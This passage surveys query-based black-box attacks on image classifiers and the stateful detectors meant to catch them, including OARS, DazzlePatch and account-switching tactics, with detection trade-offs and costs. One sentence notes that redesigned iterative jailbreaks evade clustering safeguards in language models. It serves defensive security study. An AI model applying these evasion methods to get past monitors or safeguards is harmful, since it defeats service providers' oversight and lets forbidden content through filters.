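Without OARS, every entry in this table would be 0%. NES needs about 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. With OARS, it needs about 70% more queries against Blacklight, which hardly ever stops it. The CIFAR-10 results held up when Feng and colleagues repeated them on 1,000 pictures, with success rates between 83% and 99%.

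The ordinary attacks' 0% success rates somewhat exaggerate the effect of OARS, because those attacks had to stop at the first rejection. When SurFree could replace rejected queries but didn't tune their spacing, its success rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% to 79%, nearly as high as with full OARS. Against PIHA, SurFree did slightly better without tuning (74%) than with it (67%). Against Blacklight, the three attacks that estimate gradients gained nothing from replacement alone and needed the tuning too, presumably because nearly all their usual probes are too close to the current picture.

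Blacklight did best on ImageNet against attackers who saw only labels and wanted a particular wrong label. HopSkipJump and QEBA failed half the time in this setting, even with 100,000 queries. A likely reason is that longer probes measure a curved boundary less accurately, and labels give little information to correct the error. Attackers who would accept any wrong label could succeed 93% of the time with SurFree.

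PIHA and IIoT-SDA were no more secure. For each detector, on every dataset it was tested on, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. The lowest success rate in these tests was 30%, for Boundary Attack against IIoT-SDA, but HopSkipJump, QEBA and Square Attack all reached 100% against the same detector.

For each new dataset, Feng and colleagues also chose ranges for the binary search by trying the attack on one or two inputs. This typically took less than 15 minutes and about 1,000 queries. An attacker could automate more of this tuning with reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Markov Games* (2023) describes attacks that use it to adjust their settings and their evasive moves together, based on how the classifier and its defences respond.

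### The price of an evading picture

Several image services charged $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries. At those prices, Blacklight added less than $1 to the cost of a successful NES attack on CIFAR-10. The largest increase that Feng and colleagues found was about $18, for the HopSkipJump attack on ImageNet.

These figures leave out failed attempts, which matter when half the attempts fail. If each failure uses the full 100,000 queries, HopSkipJump on ImageNet takes about 127,600 queries per success, which costs up to $191. Many attackers can still afford that, but it is a much larger obstacle than $18. NES succeeded on every ImageNet picture, so its ImageNet figure needs no such correction.

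The provider could also close accounts that collect too many rejections, but an attacker can measure the threshold without causing many. An attacker who wants a spacing that causes no rejections can abandon each spacing they try at its first rejection, so the ten steps of the binary search cause at most ten rejections.

Against the learned encoder, which closes accounts, the attacker doesn't need OARS at all. A short test shows what kind of detector is in place. The attacker sends the same picture from one account until the provider reacts, and then sends it once from a second account. If the provider reacts immediately, the accounts share a store. Otherwise each account probably has its own, and it is cheaper to run an ordinary attack across several accounts. The test takes about 50 queries and one extra account. (If the provider exempts exact duplicates, the attacker would have to use slightly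 altered copies.)

Including this test, the attacks succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases with between 2 and 21 accounts:

| Attack | Queries | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 67 | 2 |
| SurFree | 146 | 3 |
| Boundary Attack | 680 | 14 |
| NES | 861 | 18 |
| QEBA | 948 | 19 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,063 | 21 |

The 2019 tests by Chen and colleagues implied that an attacker would need 6,377 accounts for NES and 288 for Boundary Attack. The detector is no weaker now, since it still catches an ordinary attack about once every 51 queries, but the attacks in the later study needed far fewer queries.

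NES needed 325,200 queries in 2019 but only 861 in Feng and colleagues' test, because they gave it scores as well as labels. With labels alone, it had to estimate each score by querying many nearby points. This result doesn't contradict that of Chen and colleagues, who had evaluated their detector only for services that return labels alone. Boundary Attack had an easier goal in 2023, when any wrong label would do and the limit applied to the overall Euclidean distance. In 2019 it had to reach a particular wrong label with a limit on the change to each pixel.

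HopSkipJump allows the fairest comparison because it used only the model's labels and had to produce a particular one, though under the Euclidean limit. It used 21 accounts, about a fourteenth of the 288 that Boundary Attack would have used. At ten cents each, the 21 accounts cost $2.10. Detecting attacks after fewer queries would raise that price, but Feng and colleagues note that the detector's original analysis suggests this would cause many more false alarms.

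### Attempts to repair Blacklight

The most obvious fix is to make Blacklight stricter by raising its threshold, which is the largest share of the fingerprint that can differ between two pictures still counted as similar. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 makes Blacklight reject a query when more than 15 of 50 hashes match, instead of more than 25. Feng and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, and every OARS attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The attacks adjusted to the stricter threshold by spacing their queries further apart, without any change to the method.

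The window formula may explain why the stricter threshold helps so little. At the old threshold, an attacker has to change half of the windows, which takes an average change of about 1.7 brightness levels. At the new one, they have to change 70% of the windows, which takes about 2.9 levels. The larger change makes probes slightly less accurate, but the stricter threshold hurts ordinary users more, raising the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small pictures.

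Feng and colleagues also tried four other combinations of Blacklight's window length and rounding step size, each with the threshold set to keep false positives at 0.2%. Every attack still succeeded at least 80% of the time. When they replaced Blacklight's fingerprints with established perceptual hashes, NES succeeded 99% of the time against PHash and 96% against Facebook's PDQ.

Combining two detectors can catch queries that would get past one of them, but an attacker can treat the pair as a single detector and look for a spacing between queries that neither flags. Against Blacklight and PIHA together on CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded 95% of the time and QEBA 91%. The combination reduced SurFree's success rate to 63% and HopSkipJump's to 67%, but it also raises false positives, because an honest user's image is flagged if it matches a stored query in either detector.

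The provider could try to hide which queries it finds suspicious by answering them with random labels or noisy scores instead of rejecting them. Feng and colleagues didn't test this, but they expect that an attacker could recognize the false answers statistically. For example, the attacker could send near-copies of a picture that the classifier recognizes easily. If the labels vary, the attacker can tell that the copies are similar enough to be detected.

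Random answers also create a weakness. Someone who sends the same picture twice may get a wrong label the second time without altering it. With ten equally likely labels, a random answer is wrong nine times out of ten. For an upload filter that chooses between "forbidden" and "allowed", a random answer would let a forbidden picture through half the time.

OARS also seems to work on text, though less well. On film reviews, Blacklight reduced the success rate of TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms, from 100% to 0%. An adapted attack, which added or removed words and spaces until the detector accepted the queries, succeeded 78% of the time. However, it changed a fifth of the words on average, which a reader may well notice.

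### An attack that Blacklight never detected

An attacker who needs very few queries has fewer to hide. Liu, Zhang and colleagues designed such an attack, DPAttack, in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. It uses only the labels the model returns, and it changes every pixel value by the same amount, so it has to find out which values to raise and which to lower. To make a first guess without any queries, it splits the picture into small blocks, breaks each block down into frequencies as JPEG compression does, and adds more noise to the frequencies that vary most across the picture.

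This guess is usually much better than a random one. On an ImageNet classifier, the median change needed to cross the boundary was 0.069 per pixel, compared with 0.341 when the starting direction was random Gaussian noise. DPAttack then improves the guess by reversing the direction for groups of neighbouring pixels that already change in the same direction. This leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 groups instead of 150,000 separate values.

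Liu and colleagues tested DPAttack against Blacklight on one ImageNet classifier, using 200 pictures and at most 100 queries for each. They counted an attack as a failure if Blacklight flagged any of its queries. DPAttack evaded the classifier 43% of the time, with a median of 26 queries. Blacklight detected none of the DPAttack attempts, but it detected 95% to 100% of the attempts by each of six competing attacks.

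DPAttack's zero detection rate depends on noise that Liu and colleagues added to each query to get past Blacklight. Without it, Blacklight detected 76.5% of the attacks, and only 24.5% succeeded. They didn't add noise to the competing attacks, so the comparison doesn't show that DPAttack is better at hiding. Very little noise may be needed, since with windows of 50 values, an average change of 0.7 brightness levels is enough to change half of the windows. Noise on this scale might have hidden the competing attacks too, although it might have disrupted their searches more.

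The test also covers only the easier goal of causing any wrong label. Liu and colleagues say that targeted attacks are harder for their method, because the first guess contains no information about a particular class. This limit does little to protect the provider of an upload filter, because the attacker only needs a label other than "forbidden". At a success rate of 43% within 100 queries, an attacker with several suitable pictures can expect to get one through quickly.

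Hong, Zhang and colleagues had already designed an attack whose queries Blacklight never detected in any setting they tried (*Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, 2023). The attack draws its queries from a broad random distribution and guarantees a minimum probability of success. Liu and colleagues report that DPAttack matches this attack's success and detection rates with smaller changes to the picture and far fewer queries.

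A more direct approach is to exploit how the detector compares queries. According to Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, detectors like Blacklight use a fast approximation instead of thoroughly searching for the most similar pair of regions in two pictures. An attacker can therefore craft queries that closely resemble each other but share few hashes. Lee and colleagues combined this technique with Boundary Attack and evaded Blacklight with small changes to the picture. Unlike OARS, their attack doesn't need many queries to probe the detector first, so the weakness it exploits would remain even if the provider could hide rejections.

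### Putting the picture in a new frame each time

OARS must space its queries far enough apart to avoid detection while still getting useful answers, and a better detector may make this impossible. AdvQDet, a newer detector with an image encoder trained to recognize altered copies, let through only the first three of 700 queries from the OARS version of Square Attack. The attack used those three trying to measure the detector's threshold, and it never succeeded.

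*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) introduces DazzlePatch, an attack that evades the detector AdvQDet. The attacker cuts out the centre of the picture, typically 160 by 160 pixels out of 224 by 224, and places it on a different photograph for each query, so about half of each query image is new. The attacker alters the centre with Square Attack and puts the original border back at the end. Restoring the border may return the classifier to the correct label, so the attacker continues after the first wrong label until the classifier is more confident in that label. Continuing raised the success rate of a single run from 13.5% to 21%.

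The frames around the centre have to be real photographs to avoid detection. When the frames were random noise, AdvQDet flagged 99.6% of queries and only 5% of attacks succeeded. It flagged about 41% of queries when the frames were photographs of snowmobiles and snowploughs.

Ali and colleagues then added random cropping, which cuts out a randomly chosen part of each picture and enlarges it to full size before the system sees it. Cropping removes some of the border, so the centre, where the queries resemble each other, fills more of the picture the detector sees. The table compares success rates on 200 ImageNet pictures. The attacker had 700 queries per run and could retry the pictures on which earlier runs had failed. "Plain attack" is a version of Square Attack that recolours many squares at once and doesn't replace the border.

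| Runs so far | Permitted change in the latest run | Plain attack | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch against cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 31.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 22 | 0.09 | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

Cropping lowered the success rate by up to 26.5 percentage points, from 75.5% to 49.0%. This largest reduction is in the last row, with 22 runs and a permitted change almost twice as large as in the original tests of AdvQDet. In a single run at 0.05, cropping lowered the success rate by 10 points, but the relative reduction was larger, at almost half.

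AdvQDet flagged 99.7% of the plain attack's queries, leaving about two useful answers per run, but the attack still eventually succeeded on 49% of pictures. Those successes must come largely from lucky first guesses, which no detector of similar queries can prevent, and which become more likely with every run and every increase in the permitted change. DazzlePatch did much better than the plain attack without cropping and about as well with cropping. Cropping therefore seems to have removed most of the advantage of the new frames, although Ali and colleagues didn't test the plain attack against cropping.

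The 22 runs also assume that the provider empties its store between them. If it does so once a day, an attacker needs about three weeks to reach the 75.5%. The attacker also has to see scores, because Ali and colleagues left a label-only version to future work. AdvQDet answers a flagged query with the prediction it stored for the most similar earlier one, so the attacker must recognize and ignore repeated answers, which should be easy if they include exact scores.

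Against QPA, another detector designed to withstand OARS, DazzlePatch succeeded on 87.5% of pictures after 15 runs, while the plain attack succeeded on 96%. But QPA flagged only 2.6% of DazzlePatch's queries on average over the 15 runs, compared with 10.7% of the plain attack's. This lower detection rate would matter if the provider closed accounts after repeated detections.

An attacker can also adapt to cropping. Ali and colleagues shrank the central patch to 130 by 130 pixels, tried each change in 20 different frames instead of three, and raised the query limit about sevenfold, from 700 to 5,000. In a single run with a permitted change of 0.05, the success rate against AdvQDet with cropping rose from 11% to 17%, and the share of flagged queries fell from 56% to 17%.

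## Can a better detector stop attackers who adapt to it?

Attackers who adapt to a similarity detector keep their queries apart, which hinders the attack even if the detector never flags anything. The next three subsections calculate how much it hinders the attack when an idealized detector refuses every query within a distance $\tau$ of an earlier one. These calculations are derivations, not experimental results.

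### What a minimum spacing does to binary search

Suppose the attacker has already sent one blocked input and one that passes, a distance of 1 apart, and now looks for the boundary between them. The first midpoint is 1/2 away from both, the second is 1/4 away from its nearest neighbours, and the $k$-th is $2^{-k}$ away. The detector therefore allows

$$k=\lfloor\log_2(1/\tau)\rfloor$$

steps. For $\tau=0.05$ that is four, because the fifth midpoint would be only 0.031 from its neighbours. The attacker then knows the boundary's position to within 0.0625. Without the detector, ten steps would have narrowed it down to 0.001. Testing points in another order helps little, since the two queries on either side of the boundary must themselves be at least 0.05 apart.

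Noise and rate limits make an attack longer, but a spacing rule also makes its result worse. The attacker has to use the passing end of the interval, which can be up to 0.0625 beyond the boundary, and more queries on the same line can't bring it closer. This adds at most 12.5% to the cost of the evading input if the MAC is 0.5, and up to 62.5% if the MAC is 0.1. Gradient estimates also get worse, because the spacing forces the attacker to use longer probes.

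### Changes that don't affect the answer

The attacker can recover the lost precision by sending queries that are off the line. Suppose the two-feature spam filter refuses any message within 0.8 of an earlier one, and the detector also counts blank lines at the end of a message, which the filter ignores. The spammer can then repeat the whole search by hand, with no blank lines in the first message, one in the second, two in the third and so on. Any two messages are now at least 1 apart, so the filter refuses none of them, and all nine answers are the same as before. The spammer ends up with $(2.25, 6)$ and a few blank lines, at a cost of 3.5 plus the cost of the blank lines.

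Random noise can space queries apart nearly as well as changes to pixels that a neural network ignores completely, which are few. Two random changes of length $\tau/\sqrt2$ are almost exactly $\tau$ apart. If the boundary is flat, each change typically moves a picture with $d$ values only $\tau/\sqrt{2d}$ toward or away from it. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528 values, that is about $\tau/549$, so the noise hardly disturbs the search. If the boundary is curved, moving sideways also changes the distance to it, by an amount that grows roughly with the square of $\tau$. A large enough $\tau$ can therefore still hurt the attacker, but how large depends on the network.

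### Similar by which measure?

A provider could try to ignore irrelevant changes by choosing a different measure of similarity, and this choice can determine whether the detector catches an attack. The attack on the convex filter tests messages that each change a single feature of the spammer's preferred message. If two of them change different features by the same amount $C$, they are $C\sqrt2$ apart in Euclidean distance, but with 1,000 features they agree in 998. A detector that uses Euclidean distance with a $\tau$ well below $C$ lets both through. A detector that refuses any message agreeing with an earlier one in at least half of its features would refuse every query of this attack after the first, but it would also refuse most newsletters.

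The bound of 18,010 queries holds only for a provider that doesn't compare queries. Nelson and colleagues note that starting from the preferred message makes the attacker's intentions much easier to infer. They accept that many real attackers would need to be covert, but leave this out because they want to analyse the best possible attack.

### A formal trade-off

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) examines how many attack queries a detector can catch at a given false positive rate. It starts with a toy detector that rounds every feature to the nearest whole number and flags a query only if all the rounded values match an earlier query's. Each benign image is drawn from a normal distribution centered on its own grid point, and it counts as a false positive if it rounds to a different one.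 The attacker adds normal noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to each of the $d$ features.

To escape, the attacker needs only one value to round differently. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the proof gives

$$\alpha_{\text{det}}\le 1-\Bigl[1-\bigl(2\Phi(\tfrac{1}{2\beta})-1\bigr)^d\Bigr](1-\alpha_{\text{fp}}),$$

where $\alpha_{\text{det}}$ is the detection rate and $\alpha_{\text{fp}}$ the false positive rate. (The printed theorem has $(2-2\Phi(\tfrac{1}{2\beta}))^d$ in place of the square bracket. That is the probability that every value rounds differently, which makes the bound valid but practically 100% for any picture.) For a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values and a false positive rate of 1%, the limit on detection is 99.8% if the noise is a tenth of a rounding step, 82% at an eighth, and 8% at 0.15 of a step. Demanding an exact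 match is clearly hopeless, which is why Blacklight accepts a match of half the hashes.

The general theorem covers any feature extractor $H$ that roughly preserves distances, in the sense that

$$K_L\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert\le\lVert H(x_1)-H(x_2)\rVert\le K_U\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert$$

for all pairs of pictures. The detector flags a query if its features are within some threshold of an earlier query's. Let $M$ be the average distance between two honest pictures. A high threshold makes many honest pairs match, so the permitted false positive rate limits the threshold. The threshold in turn limits how much noise the detector can tolerate and still recognize a copy. Together the two steps give

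$$\alpha_{\text{det}}\le\Pr\left[\lVert\delta\rVert\le\frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{\text{fp}}}\right],$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker's noise.

This limit is much weaker than it looks. Since $K_U/K_L$ is at least 1, the bound stays close to 100% until the noise is about as long as the distance between two unrelated pictures, and noise that strong would obscure the picture. The false positive rate is also per pair of pictures. If one honest pair in a million matches and the provider has stored a million pictures, about 63% of honest uploads will match something (treating the pairs as independent). A provider therefore needs a rate far below one in a million, where the factor $1/(1-\alpha_{\text{fp}})$ barely changes. The theorem doesn't rule out a detector that catches nearly every practical attack with hardly any false alarms.

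The theorem is more useful as a guide to what makes a good feature extractor. A large $K_U/K_L$ allows an extractor to shrink the differences made by noise and stretch those between unrelated pictures, but doesn't guarantee that it will, since the theorem gives only an upper limit.

In experiments by Hooda and colleagues on the feature extractors of Blacklight and PIHA, catching more noisy copies of a picture meant more false alarms at every noise level, and stronger noise worsened this trade-off. They measured false positives on up to a million pictures from each of two collections, and detection on noisy copies of 100 pictures. On ImageNet, both extractors did badly once the noise exceeded 0.01 per pixel value. To estimate $K_U/K_L$, they compared feature distance with pixel distance for 10,000 pairs of a picture and its noisy copy. The ratios varied more for PIHA on ImageNet, which suggests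 a larger $K_U/K_L$, and PIHA did catch more copies at the same false positive rate. Two extractors are too few to confirm the theory, especially as the theorem requires a continuous extractor and neither is continuous.

Stronger noise also hurts the attacker. In the same experiments, gradients estimated with longer probes raised the classifier's error less. (The supporting theorem can't be right as printed. For 100 probes with $\beta=0.01$, it implies that the estimate is almost certainly about as long as the true gradient, but the formula for the estimate makes it about a tenth as long.) OARS, the attack that measures a detector's threshold and keeps just outside it, uses probes that are long enough to escape detection but still accurate enough to be useful.

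### Honest users with similar pictures

A stricter threshold could close that range, but it could also flag honest users who send long runs of similar pictures. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) each propose a new detector and test it on such pictures. The table shows the share of honest queries that each detector flagged. The first row comes from *Query Provenance Analysis*, and the others come from *Mind the Gap*.

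| Honest queries | Blacklight | PIHA | New detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frames from 100 YouTube videos of faces | 31.68% | 23.66% | 0.23% (QPA) |
| Heads in successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% (GWAD) |
| Infrared pictures taken from the air at night | 16.92% | not applicable | 1.29% (GWAD) |
| Street scenes filmed from a car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0% (GWAD) |

The Blacklight paper had reported a false positive rate of only 1.74% on still frames from videos, probably because its frames were less alike. A provider that serves security cameras or cars could hardly use a detector that rejects a quarter of its customers' queries. The newer detectors therefore look for something attack queries share besides similarity.

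### Query provenance analysis

Query provenance analysis (QPA) judges groups of queries instead of pairs. It links each new query to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a threshold that the provider sets using 1,000 ordinary pictures. On most datasets, it measures similarity with PIHA's feature extractor. An attack grows into a large connected group because each probe links to the picture it came from or to another probe, while most queries from honest users stay unconnected.

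The score of a group is the sum of the similarities along its links. If an attacker spaces queries so that each shares only 30% of its features with its nearest predecessor, a detector with a threshold of 50% would flag none of them. After 100 queries, however, the group has 99 links and a score of 29.7, while two nearly identical photographs from an honest user score less than 1. QPA uses a statistical outlier test to find unusually high scores. It then passes groups of more than 15 queries to a small neural network, which uses the shape of each group to classify it as an attack or not. Without that network, the average false positive rate in one test rose from 0% to 5.29%.

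Li, Zhang and colleagues tested QPA on four datasets. It flagged 96% of the queries in ordinary attacks, after 20 queries on average, with a false positive rate of 0.04%. The OARS versions of six attacks succeeded about 4% of the time on average against QPA, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. The highest success rates against QPA were 20% for Square Attack and 18% for QEBA, both on CIFAR-10, where these attacks sometimes need fewer than ten queries.

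These are strong results, but OARS was designed to beat detectors that compare pairs of queries. It is meant to keep each query away from its nearest neighbour and does nothing to hide the group. The neural network had also trained on sequences from each of the attack algorithms in the test. DazzlePatch, which gives every query a new frame, is a harder test, and QPA missed nearly all of its queries. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in language models. Safeguards that judged clusters of similar queries together stopped most existing attacks, but not attacks redesigned to get around them.

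The low false positive rate on video may also depend on the test. PIHA uses the same features and flagged 23.66% of the frames, so the improvement must come from the analysis of groups. But all the queries in this test were video frames, so there were probably many large groups and none stood out. A single video among unrelated photographs could look more suspicious. An attacker might try to exploit the same effect by running many attacks at once. Four were not enough, since QPA still flagged at least 94% of their queries on average.

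QPA clears its store every 24 hours, so a patient attacker can send about 20 queries a day and stop before being detected. Li, Zhang and colleagues divide an average of 6,721 queries per attack by 20.2 queries a day and calculate that an attack would take 333 days. This average includes attacks that need nearly 50,000 queries, which a patient attacker wouldn't choose. SurFree needs 167 queries on CIFAR-10, and QPA takes 45 to detect it, so by the same calculation SurFree would finish in about four days.

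### GWAD and the angle between steps

Gradient Watch Adversarial Detection (GWAD) compares the directions of the steps between queries rather than how far apart the queries are. For every three consecutive queries, it calculates the cosine of the angle between the step from the first to the second and the step from the second to the third.

Gradient estimation gives this angle away. HopSkipJump sends $x+u_1$, $x+u_2$, $x+u_3$ and so on, where the random changes have nearly the same length and are almost perpendicular. The two steps are $u_2-u_1$ and $u_3-u_2$, each of length $\sqrt2\,\lVert u\rVert$, so the cosine is

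$$\frac{(u_2-u_1)\cdot(u_3-u_2)}{2\lVert u\rVert^2}\approx\frac{-\lVert u\rVert^2}{2\lVert u\rVert^2}=-\frac12 .$$

NES sends its probes in opposite pairs, which gives a cosine of about $-0.71$. In a binary search, all the points lie on one line, so the cosine is 1 or $-1$.

Pictures from honest users also have an average cosine of about $-0.5$, because the same geometry applies to any three unrelated points. But their values spread widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.39 on CIFAR-10, while those of an attack cluster in a few narrow peaks. GWAD makes a histogram of the last 256 cosines and uses a small neural network to classify whether it looks like an attack.

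Making every probe longer doesn't change the angles, so the main adjustment in OARS has no effect. Park, McLaughlin and Alouani found that the OARS versions of NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA never succeeded against GWAD on CIFAR-10, and the OARS version of Square Attack succeeded 5% of the time. GWAD also recognized QEBA and SurFree, though it hadn't been trained on them. The detection rate stayed above 99% when the length of the noise varied during an attack.

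An attacker can distort the histogram by sending ordinary pictures between attack queries. GWAD still detected every attack with 1.5 ordinary pictures per attack query, but detection fell to about 80% with two and to almost zero with ten. On a busy service, other users' queries can have the same effect even if the attacker adds no ordinary pictures, so GWAD needs some way to separate queries from different users.

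Park, McLaughlin and Alouani added a filter in a version called GWAD+. It reduces every picture to a 32-by-32 drawing of its edges, compares the drawing with those of the last 100 queries, and passes on only pictures that resemble one of them. With ten ordinary pictures per attack query, GWAD+ detected four attacks at least 99.2% of the time. However, the filter brings back a similarity check, which an attacker could try to defeat first, for instance by changing the edges with a new frame. The filter's memory is also short, holding at most 1,000 queries in the tests. If an attacker sends only one in 10,000 of a service's queries, a memory of that size will rarely contain any of the attacker's earlier ones.

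Monitoring each account separately would avoid this problem. Splitting an attack among accounts doesn't change the angles much, because the probes around a picture are random whichever account sends them. The attacker therefore has to abandon each account before its histogram fills. In one experiment, 16 queries were enough to detect HopSkipJump every time. At 16 queries per account, an attack of 1,063 queries would take 67 accounts, or $6.70 at ten cents each, about three times the price of getting past the learned encoder by switching accounts.

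### Scores that drift over time

To get Boundary Attack past Blacklight, Lee and colleagues divided the row of pixel values into blocks as long as Blacklight's windows. In each block, they picked one value at random and raised or lowered it by a full rounding step. A full step changes the rounded value whatever the secret salt is, unless the pixel is already too close to black or white. Two altered copies of the same CIFAR-10 picture then share only about one window in twenty, far below the half that Blacklight requires to flag them as similar.

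The attacker has to find the window length and the rounding step by trial and error, but half a step also works about 65% of the time. Lee and colleagues show one evading picture and give no success rate, so it is hard to tell how often the attack works.

Their own detector has two phases. The first looks for similar queries, as Blacklight does, but with coarser rounding (steps of 80 brightness levels instead of 50), and it sometimes rounds a value up at random to make probing harder. It tolerates many false alarms because the second phase is meant to remove them. Once a group of similar queries reaches 15, the second phase examines the classifier's scores for the class of the first picture, in the order the queries arrived. An attacker chooses each step in response to earlier answers, so the scores should drift, whereas Lee and colleagues expect the scores of similar honest pictures to vary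 independently. The provider can use this method even if it returns only labels, because it still has access to the scores.

To tell the two apart, the detector uses the Ljung–Box test, which measures whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. In its simplest form, for $n$ scores, it calculates

$$Q=\frac{n(n+2)}{n-1}\,r_1^2,$$

where $r_1$ is the correlation between each score and the next. If 15 scores fall steadily from 0.90 to 0.62, $r_1$ is 0.8 and $Q$ is 11.7. Independent scores would produce a value that high less than once in a thousand cases. The detector flags a group if this probability is below 2.5%.

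Lee and colleagues hid the first 50 queries of each of 20 attack sequences among 5,000 ordinary pictures and 2,000 camera stills. They repeated this for five attacks. The detector caught nearly all the attack queries. It flagged no honest queries on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, where the rate reached 9% for one attack. On the same mixtures, Blacklight flagged 31% of honest queries on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet, most of them camera stills. A 6% false positive rate is still very high for a public service, though few services receive so many near-identical pictures.

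The camera stills may have been too easy a test, because Lee and colleagues shuffled them, which removes any drift in their scores. In a second test they kept the stills in order, and the detector flagged none of 100 sequences. But a car that photographs a road sign while approaching it would probably produce steadily rising scores, much like an attack. The detector could also miss an attack during a long gradient estimate, where the probes don't depend on one another's answers and their scores need not drift. The first 50 queries of HopSkipJump don't fully test this case, because the attack starts with 100 probes per estimate.

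The evidence that the detector stops adaptive attacks is weaker still. Lee and colleagues ran the OARS versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack against the first phase alone, on 20 pictures per dataset, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. But the same two attacks also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had measured success rates of 82% and 98%. The attacks in this test were evidently much weaker than Feng's, so their failure against the new detector is little evidence of its strength.

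### Attacks that end before the pattern appears

All three detectors need several queries to recognize a pattern. QPA analyzes only groups of more than 15 queries, and Lee and colleagues' detector took an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. An attack that succeeds before the detector has enough queries goes unnoticed, which is how Square Attack and QEBA sometimes beat QPA on CIFAR-10.

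A provider could judge smaller groups, but it would get more false alarms. When Li, Zhang and colleagues lowered QPA's minimum group size, a larger share of the queries it flagged came from honest users, because a group of only a few similar pictures doesn't yet have a recognizable shape.
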